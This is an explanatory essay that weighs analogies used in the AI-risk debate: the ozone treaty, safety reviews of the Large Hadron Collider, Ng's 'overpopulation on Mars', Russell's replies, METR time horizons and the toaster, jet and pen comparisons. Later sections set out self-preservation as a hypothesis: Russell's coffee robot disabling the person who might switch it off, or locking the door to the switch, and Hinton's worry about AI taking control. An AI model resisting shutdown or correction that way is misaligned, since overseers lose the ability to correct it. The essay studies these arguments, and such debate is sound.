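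Every country has since ratified the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves it, says 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. Levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen since about 2000 by roughly a third relative to the levels before the hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Recovery is slow because the old CFCs take decades to break down.

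The hole's size in any one year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) reported that the ozone shortfall peaked at 36.7 million tonnes in 2025, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. A year later, an unusually strong polar vortex produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, which peaked at 27.1 million square kilometres. Paul Newman, an ozone scientist quoted by NOAA, said it could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals were still at their 2000 level. Someone who looked only at these two years might conclude that the treaty had stopped working.

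The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies remain in place. Scientists have published the executive summary of the next edition, and the full text is due at the end of 2026, according to the NOAA Chemical Sciences Laboratory's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris, together with emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

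### Dragons at the collider

The Large Hadron Collider accelerates protons around a 27-kilometre ring under the French–Swiss border and smashes them together. In March 2008, a few months before it started up, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it. They feared it might make a tiny black hole that would sink into the Earth and consume it. They also feared strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary atomic nuclei lack. If strangelets exist, are stable and have the wrong electric charge, one might convert the nuclei it touches into more strangelets, and eventually convert the whole planet.

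When Dennis Overbye reported on the lawsuit for the *New York Times*, the physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed told him the worries had no merit. Arkani-Hamed pointed out that quantum physics gives some probability to almost anything, so there was a minuscule probability that the collider "might make dragons that might eat us up".

The remark is a good parity argument. If a probability above zero were enough reason to stop the collider, the possibility of dragons would be enough reason too. Refrigerators are a good reply to the worry that nobody can rule out an AI catastrophe for the same reason.

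But no respectable theory predicted that the collider would make dragons. Wagner and Sancho had more to go on than a probability above zero, partly because of work by Arkani-Hamed himself. In 1998 he, Savas Dimopoulos and Gia Dvali proposed that space has extra dimensions into which gravity spreads. Gravity would then be far stronger at very short distances than anyone had assumed, and other physicists soon calculated that the collider might make a microscopic black hole as often as once a second. They were looking forward to seeing this happen.

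The feared route had at least four links:

1. Extra dimensions exist and have the right size for the collider to make black holes.
2. The black holes don't evaporate.
3. At least one of them moves slowly enough to stay inside the Earth.
4. It swallows matter fast enough to do damage before the sun dies anyway.

An earlier safety study for CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, had disputed the second link in 2003. It relied on Stephen Hawking's calculation from the 1970s that black holes give off radiation and shrink, which means that ones this small should disappear in a tiny fraction of a second. Most physicists accept his reasoning, but nobody has seen a black hole evaporate. The 2008 reviewers therefore wanted an argument that would still work if Hawking was wrong.

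### What cosmic rays had already tested

They found one in cosmic rays, fast particles from space that hit the Earth all the time. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), John Ellis and four other physicists began by working out which cosmic rays match the collider. The machine's design called for head-on collisions with a total energy of 14 trillion electronvolts. A cosmic-ray proton hits a particle that is practically standing still, so much of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward and it needs far more to produce an equally violent collision. With the energy equivalent of a proton's mass at about 0.94 billion electronvolts, it needs

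(1.4 × 10¹³)² ÷ (2 × 9.4 × 10⁸) ≈ 10¹⁷ electronvolts.

Particles above that energy are rare, but the Earth is large and old. The reviewers estimated that more than 3 × 10²² of them have struck it since it formed. They expected the collider to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions over its working life, so nature has run the experiment on this planet

3 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 300,000

times over, on these rounded figures. The sun, the other stars and the other planets have taken far more hits, and they are still there.

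This too is an argument from analogy, and a strong one. The source is a cosmic-ray collision and the target is a collision in the machine. In both, any disaster would come from the energy packed into a very small space. The argument also covers disasters nobody has thought of, because it doesn't depend on knowing what the collision would produce.

Collider collisions differ from cosmic-ray collisions in one relevant way, which the reviewers took seriously. In a collider, protons meet head-on and their motions nearly cancel, so a few of the products might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. The products of a cosmic-ray collision keep moving at close to the speed of light. An electrically charged black hole made this way would still stop inside the Earth, but a neutral one could pass straight through. The Earth's survival is therefore weak evidence that neutral black holes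 trapped inside it would be harmless.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined this case in a paper published alongside the review. For objects dense enough to stop a fast neutral black hole, they chose white dwarfs, which are burnt-out stars with about as much matter as the sun in a ball the size of the Earth, and neutron stars, which are denser still. They assumed, contrary to Hawking's prediction, that the black holes never evaporate, and calculated how quickly one would grow under different theories of gravity. Under some of these theories, it would take longer than the sun's remaining life to damage the Earth. Under the others it could do so sooner, but then cosmic rays should also have left black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which would have destroyed those stars long ago. Astronomers can see white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old.

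One complication was that a strong magnetic field can slow a cosmic ray before it arrives, so the calculation relied on white dwarfs with weak fields. It still closed the gap that the simpler argument had left.

White dwarfs also avoid a bias in the evidence from the Earth's survival. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Nature* in 2005 that this survival can give a false sense of security, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. If nine planets in ten had been destroyed, the inhabitants of the tenth would still have a history of billions of years without such a disaster. Nobody lives on a white dwarf, so if black holes were destroying them, astronomers would still be around to notice that the old ones were missing.

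For strangelets, the reviewers relied partly on temperature. Strange matter, if it can exist at all, would have trouble holding together in the heat of a collision, and CERN compares this to ice not forming in hot water. The analogy is good because CERN explains that heat breaks up loosely bound things in both cases. An American collider had also been colliding heavy nuclei since 2000, under conditions more favourable to strangelets, and had produced none.

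Arkani-Hamed could joke about dragons because physicists had done this work or were about to finish it. The calculations didn't depend on the joke, but without them a worried reader would have learned from the joke only that a physicist wasn't worried.

People who think AI risk is overblown sometimes cite the collider as an earlier scare that came to nothing, and people who are worried cite the ozone layer as an earlier warning that industry laughed off. Neither precedent by itself shows whether AI is dangerous. The collider's defenders could point to a natural experiment that had already run hundreds of thousands of times, and nothing comparable exists for AI systems more capable than people. Molina and Rowland relied on a handful of reactions whose rates chemists could measure in a laboratory. The steps by which AI is usually said to lead to catastrophe are much harder to establish. Researchers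 can test some of them, such as whether a system resists correction, but only in today's systems, and the argument is mostly about later ones.

### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a different problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the collider as their main case. Suppose a careful argument shows that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. That is the chance if the argument is sound. Someone deciding whether to go ahead needs the overall chance, which also depends on the possibility that the argument is wrong.

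Let X be the disaster and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A),

where P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster given that the argument is sound. Take a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if it is sound, a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is unsound, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster in that case. These figures are purely illustrative. They give

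P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.000001 ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the figure in the argument, and 99.9 per cent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the original calculation would barely change the total, which would still be about one in a million even if the physicists lowered their estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion.

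A flaw might be in the underlying theory, in the model that applies it to the case, or in the arithmetic. One of the paper's examples is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers were highly competent and had every reason to be careful, but they wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. They expected an explosion of around 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

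A second argument helps much more than a refinement of the first. Suppose two arguments for safety are independent, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, and either one is enough to bring the risk down to one in a billion. The chance that both fail is one in a million, and the total becomes

10⁻⁹ + (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³) = 2 × 10⁻⁹.

The collider's defenders had several arguments, but they were not fully independent. The arguments from the Earth and from white dwarfs both depend on physicists' estimates of the number and composition of cosmic rays, so one mistake could weaken both.

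One objection to this argument is that someone has to choose the numbers. Ord and his colleagues did offer some evidence for the chance of a flaw. Journals had retracted 596 of about 9.4 million papers in a medical index, or roughly 6 in 100,000, and many bad papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error must be higher. But medical papers are a questionable reference class (the set of past cases that supplies the base rate) for a physics calculation that critics all over the world had tried to refute. Many flaws also don't invalidate a paper's conclusion.

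The chance of disaster given a flaw is even harder to estimate, and here the formula is open to a parity argument of its own. Suppose the argument that refrigerators can't make tornadoes has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, and that if it is unsound, the chance of a tornado is also one in a thousand. The formula then gives refrigerators a one-in-a-million chance of producing a tornado, which nobody should accept. The mistake is in the second estimate. If one explanation of why refrigerators are harmless contained an error, our other reasons for thinking them harmless would still hold, and the chance of a tornado would remain absurdly small.

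A defender of the collider can reply in the same way. If the argument from cosmic rays and stars fails, a black hole disaster still needs all four links of the route to hold. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each has a 1 in 100 chance given the ones before it. The chance of disaster after a flaw is then

0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸,

and the flaw adds only

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻¹¹

to the total, which falls back to about one in a billion. Somebody who thinks extra dimensions are likely would use larger numbers and get a larger answer. The formula is correct whichever numbers go in, since it follows from the definition of conditional probability, but it can't tell anyone whether the risk is one in a million or one in a billion.

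The difference can matter a great deal when the stakes are this high. The physicist Adrian Kent complained in 2004 about an earlier collider study that had treated a risk below 2 in 100 million as reassuring. With six billion people alive, that limit allows for

6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 120

expected deaths. Kent argued that consistency with the rules for radiation hazards would require a risk of no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. It is hard to see how any single argument could justify so small a number, because nobody can be that sure of not having made a mistake. A critic may conclude that Kent's standard would forbid almost any new experiment, and a supporter that physicists need several independent arguments before they run one.

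The formula also brings high estimates down. Suppose an argument gives a 50 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe if it is sound, and a reader thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of being sound and would otherwise put the risk at 1 per cent. Her estimate should be

(0.5 × 0.2) + (0.01 × 0.8) = 0.108,

or about 11 per cent. Here most of the total comes from the chance that the argument is right, so the best way to change her mind is to examine the argument.

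## Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who taught at Stanford and helped start Google's deep-learning team, made the best-known absurd comparison in the debate about AI risk. By early 2015 he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Ng told an interviewer that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". The interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, first ran on the website Fusion.

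Ng kept using the comparison. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes him telling a San Francisco conference in March 2016 that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." He repeated it in a talk at Stanford (Lynch, 2017). In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, a Quora answer republished by HuffPost, he pointed out that nobody has even landed on Mars yet.

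### Ng's reasons

In the 2015 interview, Ng said he saw no "realistic path" from the systems people were building to software that turns evil. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms, and gave machine translation as evidence. The best systems had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, yet they translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He said some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that this was so far away that he didn't know how to "productively work on" it.

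Ng also objected on Quora that fear of killer AI was leading policymakers to spend resources on a "phantom", when AI was about to put people out of work.

These reasons make the comparison quite different from the one about refrigerators. Nobody thinks a refrigerator will make a tornado, but Ng did think people might one day overpopulate Mars, and that this would then be a pressing problem. He also told the 2016 conference that robots might someday be intelligent enough to worry about, so someone who replies that dangerous AI is possible hasn't disagreed with him. The astronomer Martin Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, thought the dispute was basically about the timescale.

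As a parity argument, the comparison works against anyone who reasons that AI could be terrible one day and that people should therefore work on it now. The same reasoning would have us designing flats for Martians. But to show that nobody should work on AI risk yet, Ng needs something like this:

1. The danger is far off.
2. People will have enough warning to deal with it when it is closer.
3. Work done now would be useless.
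4. Therefore nobody should work on it now.

*AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes a version in which Ng states the premise about warning outright: "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out".

All three premises are true of Mars. Suppose 1,000 settlers arrive tomorrow and their numbers grow by 3 per cent a year, about as fast as the fastest-growing countries today. Without further immigration, the population would reach a billion when

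1,000 × 1.03ⁿ = 1,000,000,000,

which takes about 470 years. The settlers would see the crowding coming for generations, and they would know far more than we do about housing people on Mars.

The comparison is much worse when people apply it to a danger that already exists. Ng was talking about a superintelligence that turns on humanity, but Blumenthal and colleagues quoted him when discussing autonomous weapons, presumably because he had said "killer robots". Some of these weapons already existed by then. Rahtz (2017) noted in *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?* that automated sentry guns stood on the border between North and South Korea.

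### How long preparation takes

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, thinks Ng's argument leaves out preparation time. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, wrote Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work. The latest safe time to start is

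arrival date − time needed to prepare.

If deflecting the asteroid takes 20 years, work has to begin by 2049, but if nobody knows how long it takes, it makes sense to begin immediately.

The asteroid is a good counterexample to the idea that a distant danger can always wait, but it doesn't show that AI resembles an asteroid. Astronomers could calculate the date of the collision, and everyone who checked their calculations would agree that it was coming, whereas people disagree about whether the danger from AI exists.

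Not knowing the date is also a poor reason to wait. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that dangerous AI will arrive in 15 years and a 90 per cent chance that it will take 100. On average she expects it in

(0.1 × 15) + (0.9 × 100) = 91.5 years,

which sounds comfortably remote. But if preparation takes 20 years, she already has a 10 per cent chance of being late. A reader made a similar point in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI). He described the position of MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, as being that uncertainty gives nobody grounds to be confident of having enough time. Rahtz likewise complained that critics had mistaken the concern for a belief that human-level AI was imminent.

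### Whether early work is useless

Ng's most plausible premise in 2015 was that nobody knew how to do useful work on the problem. Someone who tried in 1850 to prevent collisions between airliners would have wasted the effort, because radio and radar didn't exist and nobody knew what an airliner would be like. Similarly, Ng expected human-level AI to use algorithms that nobody had invented yet, so safety measures designed for the systems of 2015 might not have worked for it.

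But some early work turned out to be useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people, about 900 times, which of two short clips looked more like a backflip. They wanted a way to give a system a goal that is hard to write down, partly because they were concerned about safety. Companies later used the same method to train chatbots to follow instructions. This shows that people could make progress on controlling later systems by experimenting with earlier ones. A critic can answer that the method made AI more useful and more popular without preventing any catastrophe, and may even have sped up the arrival of dangerous systems.

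How much early work to do is a separate question. Ng said in 2016 that he didn't object to committees studying the subject but didn't want to be on one. That is a reasonable way for one researcher to divide the labour. Rahtz wanted the work done, but thought the field's size in 2017 mattered less than how fast it would grow over the following decades, and he worried that ridicule would put people off joining. So the two men could have agreed that a small effort was enough for the time being, though Ng's comparison makes even that sound silly.

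### Settlers without air and aliens on their way

Russell also thinks Ng chose the wrong problem on Mars. In his view, the comparison is persuasive partly because we sense that nobody would try to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments are already spending huge sums to make AI more capable. He proposes comparing AI research to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat when they arrived.

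This is a better match in one respect, because the danger comes from a project that people are pursuing on purpose. But a lack of air would kill the first settlers within minutes, so the organisers would almost certainly notice the problem before sending anyone else. Many sceptics expect AI to be similar. They say a system that its owners can't control is a bad product, so developers will have to solve the problem as they go along. Russell expects a sufficiently capable system to try to stop people switching it off, since it can't achieve its objective once it is off. If he is right, the worst failures might appear only once they are difficult to correct. Much of his disagreement with the sceptics is about whether control problems will show up while they are still harmless, and his comparison can't settle that.

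In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a superior alien civilisation emailing humanity: "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years." As TIME recounts, the aliens receive an automatic reply saying humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

The joke works because 30 to 50 years would obviously be soon enough to justify preparing for aliens. Anyone who would prepare for them but not for AI needs a reason other than the length of the wait. One possible reason is that the aliens have told us they are coming, while nobody has a comparable guarantee about superhuman AI. Another is that the aliens already exist and have their own purposes, whereas people will decide whether to build such an AI and will have at least some influence over what it does. That may make AI less dangerous than an alien fleet, but it also lets people do more useful work in advance.

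### Moonshine

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) answered sceptics who put dangerous AI centuries away with his most famous precedent, nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The next day the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that an expert may declare something impossible only hours before someone has the idea that makes it possible.

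Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing. His colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split atoms by firing protons at them. Protons carry a positive charge, as nuclei do, so the nuclei repel them and very few of the protons cause a reaction. The machine used far more energy than the reactions released. Szilard thought of using neutrons, which have no charge and can enter a nucleus easily. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of reactions could double at each step. After 80 doublings there would be

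2⁸⁰ ≈ 10²⁴

of them, about as many as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

Rutherford judged what was possible by the equipment he had. Ng did something similar when he said he saw no realistic path from "the stuff we work on today". He wrote on Quora that nearly all the economic value of deep learning came from examples that people had labelled, and that their supply was limited. He mentioned other methods that might escape this limit but said nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come, which is hard to reconcile with his confidence that the danger was centuries away. Within a few years, developers were training language models mainly to predict the next word in ordinary text, which nobody has to label.

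Szilard didn't know which element could sustain a chain reaction, and he spent years looking for one without success. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent on the chain reaction, to say there was no longer any point in maintaining it. That same week two chemists in Berlin were reporting the results that led physicists to recognise nuclear fission. By March 1939 Szilard had seen uranium give off the extra neutrons he needed. People who think early work is useless can cite his years of failed searching, but he also had very little warning, even though he had been watching for this discovery longer than anyone.

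A few famous mistakes don't show that experts who dismiss ideas are usually wrong. *Book Review* (2020), a review of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* on the blog Slate Star Codex, half-jokingly cites Clarke's First Law, which holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Nobody established this by counting. Suppose eminent scientists dismiss 200 ideas and are wrong about 10 of them. Popular histories will retell only those 10, so readers will get the impression that such dismissals are nearly always wrong, even though 95 per cent of them were correct. Russell himself says that none of this proves AI will be the end of the world.

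Even so, an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time may not be reassuring enough when the stakes are high. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about chain reactions, and Fermi said "Nuts!" Fermi explained that he meant there was a remote possibility, which he put at 10 per cent when Rabi asked. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if people may die of it.

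### How far off the danger looks in 2026

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that a system completes half the time, where the length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put it at 16 hours or more. The horizon had therefore grown by a factor of at least

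(16 × 60) ÷ 3.5 ≈ 274 ≈ 2⁸,

or about eight doublings in three years. That is one every four and a half months.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so this figure can't show how far past 16 hours the model got. Most of the tasks involve software, and a system that fails half the time on a two-day programming job may be worse at work that is harder to check. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers nonprofit, reported that models that had improved greatly at mathematics and coding still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company said this had made him expect human-level AI later than he had before. The same piece noted that many people thought new AI agents were changing the situation in early 2026.

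A time horizon measures ability, and a system could be very capable without being dangerous. But METR's results are evidence against the idea that current methods were far from producing systems that can work independently for long.

Forecasters disagree widely about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task, will arrive. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 as its users' estimate for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reported later dates from a panel it surveyed in April and May. To count as AGI in the survey, AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI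 existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) in 2047.

The 2050 figure is easy to misread, because it leaves out the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

so an even chance comes somewhat later. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

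Even if AGI is probably decades away, someone who gives it a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 can't consistently treat it like overpopulation on Mars, unless preparation would take very little time or AGI would pose no danger.

### What Ng says now

Ng still thinks human-level AI is a long way off. In 2025 he wrote that it would be decades or longer before AI could do any intellectual task a person can. In February 2026 he told *Fast Company* that such AI was closer than before but still "many decades away", according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*.

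In his New Year letter, in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), he complains that businesses claim to be close to AGI only by lowering the standard for it, which misleads students and chief executives. He proposes a stricter test. A judge designs several days of remote work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, and the system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. Because the judge doesn't reveal the tasks in advance, developers can't tune a system to them.

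Ng's test would be a good way to check whether AGI had arrived, but a pass would come too late to serve as a warning. To get a warning, people need to track how close systems are getting, as METR tries to do. But METR's tasks stop being reliable at a length of about two working days, which is roughly where Ng's test begins.

In 2015 Ng said evil AI was hundreds or thousands of years away, and in 2026 he said human-level AI was many decades away. These are different events, so he may not have changed his mind about either. But "many decades" could easily mean 30 to 50 years, which is how long the aliens take to arrive in Russell's analogy.

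Ng's recent criticism of extinction warnings relies less on timing. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that they were "much more science fiction than science", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. He also called them a wave of PR and suggested that the industry had used such warnings before to influence regulation. Constantin (2026) reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that he had said the same to a US Senate forum in 2023. Companies may well have such motives, but a warning that serves a company's interests can still be correct. "Science fiction" is a stronger charge than his comparison with Mars, because it suggests that the route to extinction is fanciful as well as long. To support it, Ng would need to say which step he thinks is fanciful.

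He does accept that AI poses real risks, including to cybersecurity, and wants developers to treat them as "practical engineering problems" and improve their testing and safeguards. In 2015 he said he couldn't see how to work productively on AI turning evil. Researchers can now test whether a system ignores its instructions or resists correction, and they use many of the same methods to look for the risks he takes seriously.

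## Toasters, jet planes and ballpoint pens

Ng's comparison with Mars is about when AI might become dangerous. Other sceptics think the date doesn't matter, because AI is a tool and a better tool doesn't turn on the people who use it. The best-known comparisons of this kind involve toasters, jet planes and ballpoint pens. Their authors were answering different worries, though people often repeat the comparisons as if they were interchangeable.

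### What the authors said

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. Andreessen (2023) says that people own and control AI "like any other technology", and that it won't "spring to life" and decide to murder the human race. Fortune (2023) quoted his most famous line, that AI "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will." His reason is that AI isn't alive, so it has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone. Evolution shaped living things to fight for survival, he argues, and nothing similar happened to computers.

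The jet planes come from the psychologist Steven Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, in a passage adapted in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*. Pinker was answering the argument that people have used their intelligence to domesticate or exterminate less intelligent animals, so a superintelligent AI would do the same to us. He thinks this makes about as much sense as worrying that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will someday "swoop out of the sky and seize our cattle".

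Pinker believes intelligence can be separated from motivation, much as flight can be separated from hunger. An eagle flies to seize animals because it is hungry, but engineers built planes that fly without being hungry. Natural selection gave people both intelligence and a tendency to dominate rivals and amass resources, but he thinks a designed system could have intelligence without that tendency. He mentions the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

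This is a good answer to the argument he describes. Anyone who predicts how machines will treat people from how people treat animals has to explain why the machines would want to act the same way, and superior ability doesn't explain that.

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, compared AI to ballpoint pens. In 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he posted a comic dialogue on Twitter in which an engineer invents the pen. Critics complain that people will use it to write propaganda and hate speech, and they demand a ban. A pencil magnate agrees that pens are very dangerous and suggests that the government require a licence to make them.

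LeCun's joke is about misuse and regulation. It works against anyone who would restrict a technology merely because someone could do harm with it, and LeCun is right that established companies may welcome rules that keep out competitors. But the joke doesn't answer a warning about losing control of AI, because it assumes that a person chooses every word the pen writes.

### The mechanism they need

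Pinker doesn't call AI a toaster, and Andreessen doesn't mention eagles, but they share an argument:

1. Tools have no wants of their own.
2. AI is a tool.
3. Something with no wants of its own will not turn on people, however capable it becomes.
4. Therefore more capable AI will not turn on people.

This inductive analogy works only if AI shares whatever makes the tools safe. Andreessen is right that AI isn't alive, but that can't fully explain why the tools are safe. A chess program isn't alive and has no feelings about its opponent, yet it will trap its opponent's queen if it can. A toaster is harmless because, like a refrigerator, it has only one way of doing its job and can't look for another. If AI systems compare possible actions and choose the one that leads to the best result, they lack the feature that makes the toaster safe, even if they have no desires in the ordinary sense.

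A system that chooses this way can also acquire aims that nobody gave it. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules and the result of each game. Nobody told it to protect its queen, but it learned to do so because players who lose their queens usually lose the game. But AlphaZero never tried to stop anyone from switching off its computer, because its only possible actions were chess moves and it had no information about the world outside the board.

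Even a very simple machine can work against the people in charge of it. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings caused software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought to bring it up. The software had no desires and no awareness of the pilots. A sceptic can reasonably call this an ordinary engineering failure, which Boeing later fixed. But it shows that a machine can do serious harm without being hostile, so step 3 holds only if "turn on people" means to attack them out of hostility.

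### A robot that fetches coffee

People who worry about AI usually reply that a system doesn't need hostile wants to be dangerous, because almost any goal gives it a reason to pursue certain other goals. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, explain this by distinguishing final goals, which a system ultimately aims at, from instrumental goals, which are useful only as steps towards them. Instrumental goals include acquiring resources, stopping people from changing the final goal, and avoiding shutdown, which Russell expects capable systems to attempt. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental ones.

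In September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published an essay in *Scientific American* called *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. In their view, animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, and a machine would have one only if somebody built it in. They thought people should worry more about AI weapons and economic disruption.

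When LeCun shared the essay on Facebook, Stuart Russell replied with an imaginary robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off before it returns, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell claimed that the best strategy for fetching coffee must include pressing it, although nobody has given the robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

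The calculation is short. Let the reward be 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p* be the chance that the person switches the robot off. To keep things simple, suppose nothing else can go wrong. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is

1 − *p*,

and if it presses the button, its expected reward is 1. When *p* is 1 in 100, the choice is between 0.99 and 1, so a robot that cares about nothing else will press the button.

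Bengio asked LeCun how he would respond. LeCun said that once the robot had delivered the coffee, it would have no reason to preserve itself, so people could switch it off. More importantly, he thought nobody competent would build a powerful machine with such an objective and no safeguards. He said designers could add terms to the objective that rule out bad behaviour, and add more if something unforeseen happened, much as laws and education shape what people do. He also said that physical attack could stop even a superintelligent machine, and that a second machine built only to neutralise the first would win if it had similar computing power.

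As a safeguard, the designers could subtract a penalty *c* from the reward whenever the robot presses the button. The expected reward for pressing it is then 1 − *c*, which is less than the 1 − *p* for not pressing it whenever *c* is larger than *p*. If *p* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.05, the robot expects 0.95 from pressing the button and 0.99 from not pressing it, so it leaves the person alone. But suppose the robot could also lock the kitchen door so that the person can't reach the switch. If the designers didn't think to penalize that, locking the door brings the expected reward back to 1. They can add a penalty for it later only if the robot doesn't stop them.

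LeCun and Russell therefore disagreed about how hard it is to write a good objective and correct a bad one. LeCun's comparison with law is partly encouraging, because most people obey most laws most of the time. But companies pay lawyers to find gaps in laws, and a more capable system might find more of them.

Pinker makes LeCun's point more sharply. He says the feared scenarios are self-refuting because they require people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require a brilliant AI that makes elementary mistakes about what people meant, when Pinker considers interpreting intentions part of intelligence.

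He is probably right that a capable system would understand what people meant, but this doesn't settle whether it would act on that understanding. Pinker himself says that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", and a smart system might or might not want to do what people meant. Hinton draws this distinction in an interview reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). He imagines telling an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that the point was to give people a better world to live in. Hinton still worries about the smart one, because he thinks today's systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal they are given and might take control from people to do so.

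Russell's coffee robot is a toy example. It pursues one objective perfectly, and it knows about the button, the person and the switch. A critic can object that real AI systems are different, because developers now train them on vast amounts of human writing and then on many kinds of feedback, and the resulting systems may not have anything like a single objective. But the example still shows one case in which a machine would act against someone without a built-in drive to do so, so a sceptic can't rest the argument on the absence of such drives.

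After this exchange, the toaster comparison added very little to the argument, since nobody has to add terms to a toaster's objective to prevent it from disabling its owner. LeCun was relying on careful designers. That is a much better reason for optimism than the idea that machines have no wants, but it means that the safety of AI depends on how well people design it. He was still using the older argument in June 2023, when he told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends.

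### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

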